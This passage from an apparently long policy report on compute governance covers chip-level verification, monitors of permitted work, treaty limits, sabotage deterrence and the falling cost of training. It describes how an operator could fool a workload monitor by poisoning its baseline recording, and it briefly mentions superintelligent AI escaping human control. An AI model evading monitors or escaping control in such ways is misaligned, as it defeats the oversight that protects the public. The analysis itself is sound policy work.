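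The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making that recording, the monitor will treat training as permitted. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm level completely hid a later training run. The monitor also raised no alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

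The experiment is encouraging, but it was run under conditions far from those of a treaty. It used one chip and a model of 168 million weights, and the operator did not adapt its tricks to the detector. At the same error rate per chip, a cluster of 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting.

**Licences enforced on the chip** would let it keep working only with permission. In one design, thousands of tiny security blocks each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the blocks disable parts of the chip until its owner gets a new, digitally signed licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up only 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that the blocks would need to be larger to resist attacks such as sudden changes in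 voltage. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by licence, but nobody has built a licensing system that could withstand attacks by a government with the chip in its laboratory.

**FlexHEG** ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee") is a more ambitious design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a second processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could record the chip's work and sign statements about it. Processors on many chips could combine their records into a statement such as "this model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP", without revealing the exact amount, the data or the method.

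The enclosure would erase the secret signing key if someone broke into it, and could destroy the chip. States could also have the processor enforce rules, for instance by preventing a very large run from starting unless an agreed group of governments approves it. The design would be public so that each government could look for hidden weaknesses.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of hardware-enabled guarantees is feasible, but accept that early versions may be less secure. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a few chips. Ansari argues that doing this to thousands would be impractical, and that a hidden weakness inserted during design or manufacture is the greater danger. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a breakable enclosure is enough for verification if tampering with many devices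 leaves visible signs.

The political difficulty may be greater. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept chips that the other can switch off. A state that designs its own chips can leave out the security features, so each side would need access to the other's factories as well as its data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the related problem of how an operator can prove that a cluster ran no undeclared work when the two sides have no processor they both trust.

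Features built into chips would also take years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years to reach wide use. If work began now, they would reach wide use in 2032 at the earliest, and by then more countries may be able to make advanced chips. Location checks on exported chips could come sooner, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using these checks to test methods for later agreements.

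### Finding chips that a state has not declared

All these methods require inspectors to know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals for international agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips is the hardest part.

Satellites can reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site holds roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents and needs large cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

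These limits assume that the state is not trying to hide the site. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. The smallest such site could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run within a year, and the largest could do it in about a month. Outside observers might therefore miss a frontier training run.

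Sales records help narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data on 20.2 million AI chips. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect many of the rest to be traceable too, but around a million to remain unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than this public research. But to find an undeclared site, they would probably depend as much on informants and intercepted messages as on technical checks.

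### A treaty limit on training

The most detailed treaty proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They mainly want to prevent AI far more intelligent than humans from escaping human control, but their agreement would also limit what a state could train for use against others.

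The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. Its main limits are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a monitored facility.

The limit of 16 chips, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, makes sense alongside the other two limits. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored owner could therefore train small models but would take too long to secretly exceed the main limit.

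The treaty's limit is much stricter than existing law. Kimi K2.5, which is below every reporting threshold now in force, took nearly six times as much compute as the treaty would allow. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. A low limit leaves a safety margin as algorithms improve, but it also requires inspectors to find much smaller clusters, which satellites miss.

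Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design used in today's language models, reduced the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold. Without limits on research, ordinary computers might eventually be enough to train powerful models. Inspectors would enforce these limits by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers, which is harder than counting chips.

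The main objection to such a treaty is that governments do not want one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that armed forces want the very capabilities, such as hacking, that would be grounds for a halt. They also argue that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, since each side would fear that the other was working in secret.

Scher and colleagues answer the point about verification by making inspection central to their plan. They concede that the political will is missing, but think leaders would act if they understood the danger, and suggest starting with less demanding steps such as exchanging information. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to quick cooperation, even between rivals. A treaty prepared in advance could be valuable after a similar shock, but it restrains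 no state before then. Even a successful treaty on training would leave existing models in use.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence that does not depend on a treaty. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals will try to disable the project. That prospect should deter states from starting such a project.

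Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. A rival would begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the training or make chips fail more often. After that it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. The best argument for this approach is that a giant data centre is hard to protect. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long, and spies, hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it.

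Critics worry that sabotage could lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that states might learn to protect their projects against cyberattack and other sabotage. That would leave a missile strike as the only threat, a dangerously unstable situation. The paper also predicts that deterrence will slow AI development but not stop it permanently.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can reduce the danger by making clear in advance how they would respond, building large data centres far from cities, and improving their ability to disrupt rivals' projects without violence. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves ordinary customers. Their approach therefore depends partly on verification, because a state needs good information about a rival's project before it can decide whether to sabotage it.

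Deterrence also works poorly against some kinds of misuse. It might discourage a huge, conspicuous project to achieve military dominance, but a state training a model for cyberattacks might need no more compute than a commercial developer, and its data centre would look much the same from outside. Rivals would have to either be willing to attack what could be an ordinary business or let most such projects go ahead.

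### Political principles

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain plans to seek support for a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

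Principles are easier to agree on than inspections, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. Agreed principles could also lead to firmer commitments. Scher and colleagues' plan begins with confidence-building measures, and a shared system for reporting incidents would give officials from rival states a reason to talk regularly.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees an opportunity for Britain to lead but stresses that it needs the United States and China to join. Even if both signed the compact, none of its three measures would cap the size of a training run or let one country inspect another's chips. A government could therefore endorse it and still build a model for attacks. The compact would help restrain such a government only if later agreements added limits and ways to check compliance.

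### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Supporters of verification often point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, so inspectors have to check how countries use them. Shavit sees a similar problem with AI chips, which can train harmless or dangerous models. Both technologies also depend on expensive physical inputs that few suppliers make and officials can count. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, which suggests that inspections and control of materials can help even when the underlying science is widely known.

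Chips are harder to trace than uranium because they give off no radiation for border guards to detect. The nuclear nonproliferation system also took decades to build, and the IAEA depends on the consent of the countries it inspects. The IAEA cannot switch off a reactor, whereas some proposals for AI would let outsiders disable chips.

A bigger difference is that model weights can be copied. A country that wants a second bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, but one that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips allow, or give one to an ally. FlexHEG could reduce this risk by encrypting a model so that it runs only on approved chips, but the model would have to be trained on chips with that protection.

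Inspectors therefore need to find a forbidden training run before it finishes. Shavit's figure of 232 inspectors is for detecting a run within 30 days of its completion, when the state might already have copied the model and hidden the copies. Shavit suggests catching runs earlier by looking for a fraction of the forbidden amount of compute. Catching the same run a tenth of the way through training would require roughly ten times as many inspections, and about 2,300 inspectors.

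## How long does control of compute delay an attacker, and at what price?

Export controls, customer checks and treaty inspections work by making it hard to get enough compute for a large training run. But the compute needed for a given capability falls every year. On a middle estimate of how fast it falls, making compute ten times as expensive for an attacker delays them by only about ten months. Defenders can use that time, but the controls also give governments more power over who may use a valuable technology.

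### The frontier gets dearer while existing capabilities get cheaper

The cost of the best models keeps rising because leading developers are competing to outspend each other. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although not all of that goes on training. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues cited a projection that, if trends continued, training a state-of-the-art system in 2032 would cost about 2.2 per cent of US GDP, similar to the annual cost of the Apollo programme.

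Matching an existing AI capability gets cheaper over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

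Two trends cause this fall. Newer chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms and training data reduce the number of operations needed. The effects multiply:

cost after *n* years = today's cost ÷ (yearly gain in algorithms × yearly gain in hardware)<sup>*n*</sup>

Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress, including better data and post-training, cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 10 each year. Together, these gains would divide the cost of reaching that capability by about 14.9 each year.

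Suppose a final training run costs $100 million today, enough for about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the November 2026 rental price. After one year, a run producing an equally capable model would cost $6.7 million, and after two years about $450,000. The time it takes to reach $1 million is:

log 100 ÷ log 14.9 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 20 months

The same method shows how long a higher price delays an attacker with a fixed budget:

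delay = log(price increase) ÷ log(yearly gain in algorithms × yearly gain in hardware)

| Yearly gain in algorithms | Time for the cost to fall from $100 million to $1 million | Delay from making compute ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 months | 25 months |
| 3 | 37 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 10 months |
| 20 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 50 | 13 months | 6 months |

Small price increases therefore delay a buyer very little. IFP estimated that a training cluster built from Nvidia's proposed B30A would cost about 20 per cent more than one built from Nvidia's best chip. With a 14.9-fold yearly gain, that extra cost would delay a buyer by 25 days.

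An attacker who can't get newer chips misses the hardware gain, but this adds little delay. With a tenfold gain in algorithms alone, the cost would take 24 months to fall to $1 million, less than four months longer than with both gains. Renters may also miss the hardware gain, at least for a while. The rental price of an H100 rose between late 2025 and late 2026.

A limit on the number of chips delays an attacker longer than a modest price increase does, but its effect also fades as algorithms improve. The November 2026 export rule lets an overseas data centre rent about 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. Finishing a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three months takes about 40 times as many. 760 H100s will be enough to match that run's capability after about 19 months if algorithms improve tenfold a year, or after a little over three years if they improve threefold a year. Officials would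 have to keep lowering the threshold to keep the same capability out of reach for longer.

All these delays apply only if nobody publishes a model with the capability in question. Open-weight models are four to eight months behind the frontier, so an attacker may be able to download such a model long before training one becomes cheap.

### How reliable is the algorithmic rate?

The gain in hardware is fairly well established. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval is 36 to 66 per cent a year, and using either end of it changes the 20-month result by less than two months. The gain in algorithms is far less certain, since Ho's 80 per cent interval runs from 2 to 50, which covers nearly the whole range of the table.

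*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that put algorithmic progress at roughly three to four times a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 or 60 times a year from models released between 2023 and 2025, depending on the averaging method. It forecasts a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

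These figures vary so much because researchers usually infer them from released models. They choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the compute needed fell. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and there may be only a handful of models at each level. Ho notes that this method occasionally gives absurd results, such as an efficiency gain of 30,000 times a year. Developers also tune models to popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

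An attacker might not get the full gain. Ho thinks most of the progress may come from better data, and leading developers spend billions of dollars on data. An attacker would have to buy similar data, produce it, or generate it with an existing model. Distillation can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute, but somebody had to build the larger model first.

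Some improvements also work better in large training runs. In experiments that Ho describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that much of the measured progress would not have appeared unless developers had also been using more compute. If so, the compute needed by an attacker confined to small runs would fall more slowly than the headline figures imply. However, the experiments used tiny models, and Ho warns against extrapolating the results to runs millions of times larger.

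An attacker who cannot use other developers' models, data or unpublished methods is probably closer to the slower rows of the table. One who can learn from good open-weight models may be closer to the middle rows. The formula covers only the final training run. Experiments and salaries may not get cheaper at the same rate, so the full project could remain unaffordable for longer.

### The price of using AI is a different figure

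Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

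That is close to the 14.9-fold figure for training, but it measures what a user pays to run a finished model. It also reflects competition between companies. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason, they suggest, is that a company can briefly charge extra for something nobody else offers. Using their figure in the formula instead of the algorithmic gain would mix the price of using a model with the cost of making one.

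An attacker who already has a capable model can make many more attempts each year on the same budget, because the price of running the model is falling. Controls on training don't prevent this.

### More attackers, but stronger defenders

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that everyone can reach a higher level for the same money, including those who were already ahead.

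They illustrate this with three groups: large investors in compute, who advance the frontier; companies that spend a lot without trying to lead; and individuals, academics and small projects with little compute. When a dangerous capability first becomes possible, only the large investors can train a model that has it. The second group can do so later, and eventually almost anyone can. By then, the large investors have moved on to more capable models.

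If budgets stay fixed, the formula also gives how long the lead lasts. A developer that can spend $100 million will stay about 20 months ahead of an attacker with $1 million if algorithms improve tenfold a year, or 37 months ahead if they improve threefold. Faster progress gives defenders less time to respond to each new capability, even though they can still buy 100 times as much compute as the attacker.

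Leading developers lengthen their lead by continuing to raise their budgets and by keeping some of their methods secret. Publishing a model's weights immediately ends the lead for that model.

This lead is the main reason a temporary control can be useful. Developers who find that a new model can break into computer systems could use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a similar model. Pilz and colleagues also suggest automatic detection of cyberattacks and disinformation. Defenders can usually run many more copies of their models, which may partly compensate when an attacker's model approaches theirs in quality. Compute controls give defenders more time to use these advantages by keeping the attacker's compute budget low.

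### When a stronger model does not protect anyone

A better model may not help defenders if attacking is much easier than defending. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable one might not help defenders find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. A cure also takes time to test, manufacture and distribute, even if a model helps find it quickly.

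Even when defenders can find a solution first, they still have to deploy it. GLM-5.3 turned Mozilla's security fixes for Firefox into working attacks while users who had not yet installed the updates were still exposed.

The lead in quality may also shrink. Software was recognising handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so further improvements added little. If a harmful task has a similar ceiling, attackers who reach it will have caught up with the leaders. A well-funded state may be close behind from the start, with models only slightly worse than the defenders'.

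Defenders can waste their lead in other ways. Developers do not always notice a dangerous capability before they release a model. They may have no commercial reason to build defences, so governments might have to pay them. Some defences would need access to sensitive networks or permission to act without human approval, and others would involve reading private messages.

In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Heim described compute governance as a way to gain some years. He and Wiblin thought that lasting protection would have to come from defensive AI systems that stayed ahead of attackers' systems. They found this unsettling because such systems might fight one another too fast for people to follow or take part in. Heim was somewhat more hopeful than Wiblin, partly because most people with access to dangerous tools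 do not want to use them for harm.

### Capability gains outside training

The delay is shorter if an attacker can make a weak model perform like a strong one. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways to do this without a new large training run.

One method is to give the model more compute while it runs, so that it can reason for longer or try several answers and combine them. One such technique let a 4-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

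Attackers can also build better software around the model, such as tools it can use or a system that divides a task among several copies. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Building a good system takes skill, but once somebody has worked out how, others can copy the method freely.

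The remaining way to gain capability is to combine the model with special data, expertise or equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute would. Governments have more of these assets than anyone else, including classified weapons research and knowledge of undisclosed software flaws, so this approach is most useful to the states that are also best able to train their own models.

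If a combination of these methods lets a model do a harmful task with a tenth of the training compute otherwise required, then at a 14.9-fold yearly gain, an attacker can train such a model ten months earlier. This cancels the delay from making compute ten times as expensive.

Leading developers can use the same methods, so attackers do not automatically catch up. Goemans and colleagues note that complex setups of tools and agents can help a highly capable model more than a weaker one, which would widen the gap. Running a model for longer also takes chips, and an attacker who needs thousands of copies may have to rent those chips from a company that can notice. But a single long attempt at a difficult task takes few chips, and limits on large training runs will not prevent it.

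Goemans and colleagues conclude that governments should add oversight of cloud services, AI agents and the companies that provide them, and help society withstand misuse. They accept that some of these measures may face insurmountable legal or technical obstacles.

### Should governments deny access or prepare for it?

Analysts disagree about how much to invest in compute controls that become less effective over time. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang favour nonproliferation alongside deterrence between major powers. They want governments to track advanced chips, stop smuggling and protect model weights to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

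The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread like others. They prioritise resilience, which means strengthening the defences an attacker has to get past whichever model the attacker uses, such as secure software and controls on the materials needed for biological weapons.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner also rejects nonproliferation as the main strategy, but gives more weight to timing. She argues that society should use the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting who develops and obtains AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and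 that such limits block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They want adaptation to complement those limits.

One disagreement is over whether compute is a bottleneck. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly but at least partly enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues think chips may be even easier to control, because a single company controls some steps in making them, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

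Sastry and colleagues have the better case for a new frontier model, because few organisations can get enough chips to train one. But unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold every year, so chips may no longer be much of a bottleneck for a capability that is two or three years old.

They also disagree about whether society can adapt in time. Supporters of resilience can point to measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as companies that make DNA to order screening their orders for dangerous sequences, and governments controlling laboratory equipment. Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that one successful biological attack might be intolerable, and that nobody can promise the screening will be in place everywhere before the capability spreads.

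The delay may be very short. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out ten weeks later and rivalled leading American models on important benchmarks, though not on cyber tasks. Even 12 months is little time for a hospital or water company to replace equipment it expected to keep for decades.

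Another dispute is over how much power governments should have. Toner describes adaptation as less authoritarian than nonproliferation, which would require watching ever more people as dangerous models became easier to build. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that protecting AI systems will come to resemble cybersecurity or fraud prevention, with continuous monitoring and repair. It warns that too much emphasis on denying access would weaken American security and American companies.

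The numbers support Toner's view of what compute controls can do. If a tenfold price increase delays attackers by 6 to 25 months, the controls cannot keep a capability from them permanently, but defenders could do a lot in that time. Preparing for wider access does not require giving up the controls. Heim and Markus Anderljung helped write both Sastry and colleagues' case for compute governance and Bernardi and colleagues' case for adaptation.

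The remaining disagreement is mainly about exceptions. Pilz and colleagues think some capabilities could be so dangerous and so hard to defend against that governments would have to restrict them directly, perhaps by suspending whole areas of research. People who expect many such capabilities will accept much more intrusive controls than those who expect few or none.

### Power and privacy

Whoever controls compute also controls a growing part of the economy. Sastry and colleagues warn that officials could use that control to entrench themselves or suppress dissent, and that large companies could try to use the rules against smaller competitors. A remote switch that lets a regulator turn off dangerous chips would be a target for hackers.

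Arbitrary decisions are a more ordinary danger. According to an article in Lawfare, some government review of frontier models will probably be necessary, but a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority is unlikely to make them reliably safer. Approval might depend on how well a company gets on with the government. Officials deciding who may buy or rent chips could also reward friends and punish critics.

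Sastry and colleagues suggest legal protections. A statute could limit the kinds of control a regulator may impose and the information it may demand. Companies could comment on proposed rules and challenge decisions in court, while internal inspectors, whistleblower protections and public reports would help expose abuse. These safeguards would do little to restrain a government that controls its courts, and an international system of compute controls might give that government new powers over its own people.

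Monitoring also threatens privacy. Cloud companies hold sensitive information about their customers, and Sastry and colleagues note that requiring them to share it could expose people's data and trade secrets. A leak could also speed up the spread of dangerous capabilities, since details of how a leading model was trained would help rivals copy it.

Their main reply is that controls should cover only very large amounts of specialised compute. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. When they wrote, renting enough compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP run cost at least $100 million, so checking only customers who rent that much would not affect consumers, university laboratories or start-ups. They add that these checks could use the usage records cloud companies already keep.

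This reply is convincing for frontier models but becomes weaker as training needs less compute. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, catching everyone who can match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model would require a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. That is about 300 H100s for three months, which many universities and start-ups could use for legitimate work. A government could protect their privacy by keeping its threshold high, but it would then stop controlling who can train a model as capable as today's. If it keeps lowering the threshold, it has to monitor many more people for a smaller benefit.

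### Researchers, poorer countries and rival chipmakers

Restrictions can do the most harm to people who already have little compute. A large company can employ lawyers to deal with licences, while a university or a small cloud company may go without. If companies in richer countries control the strongest models, poorer countries may also depend on those companies for protection against AI attacks.

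Open-weight models reduce this dependence. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Pilz and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to publish the weights of advanced models, and to give responsible researchers controlled access instead. That would help researchers whom the developer judges responsible, but a local company that wants to build its own product might not qualify.

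Governments can offset some of the exclusion by subsidising compute for universities and for countries that have little of it. Export controls do not automatically come with these subsidies, so a government has to choose to pay for them.

Export controls also give the countries they exclude a stronger reason to make their own chips, which may make the controls less effective later. Sastry and colleagues warn that China could eventually build a supply chain without American involvement, which would leave the United States much less able to govern AI through compute.

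This drawback could take a long time to appear. Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and China would probably want its own chip industry even without the controls. If training a given model becomes 100 times cheaper within two or three years, the controls will stop serving some of their present purposes before a Chinese alternative can replace Nvidia. Such an alternative would matter more for a future treaty, because the United States could no longer offer or withhold chips to persuade China to accept inspections.

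Because the costs vary so much, Sastry and colleagues propose using compute controls only against harms that governments need to prevent. For most harms, a fine or lawsuit afterwards is enough, but no attacker could compensate the victims of a catastrophe. They also want regulators to review the controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year. Regulators could then tighten rules that no longer catch dangerous projects, or remove rules that restrict things anybody can already buy.
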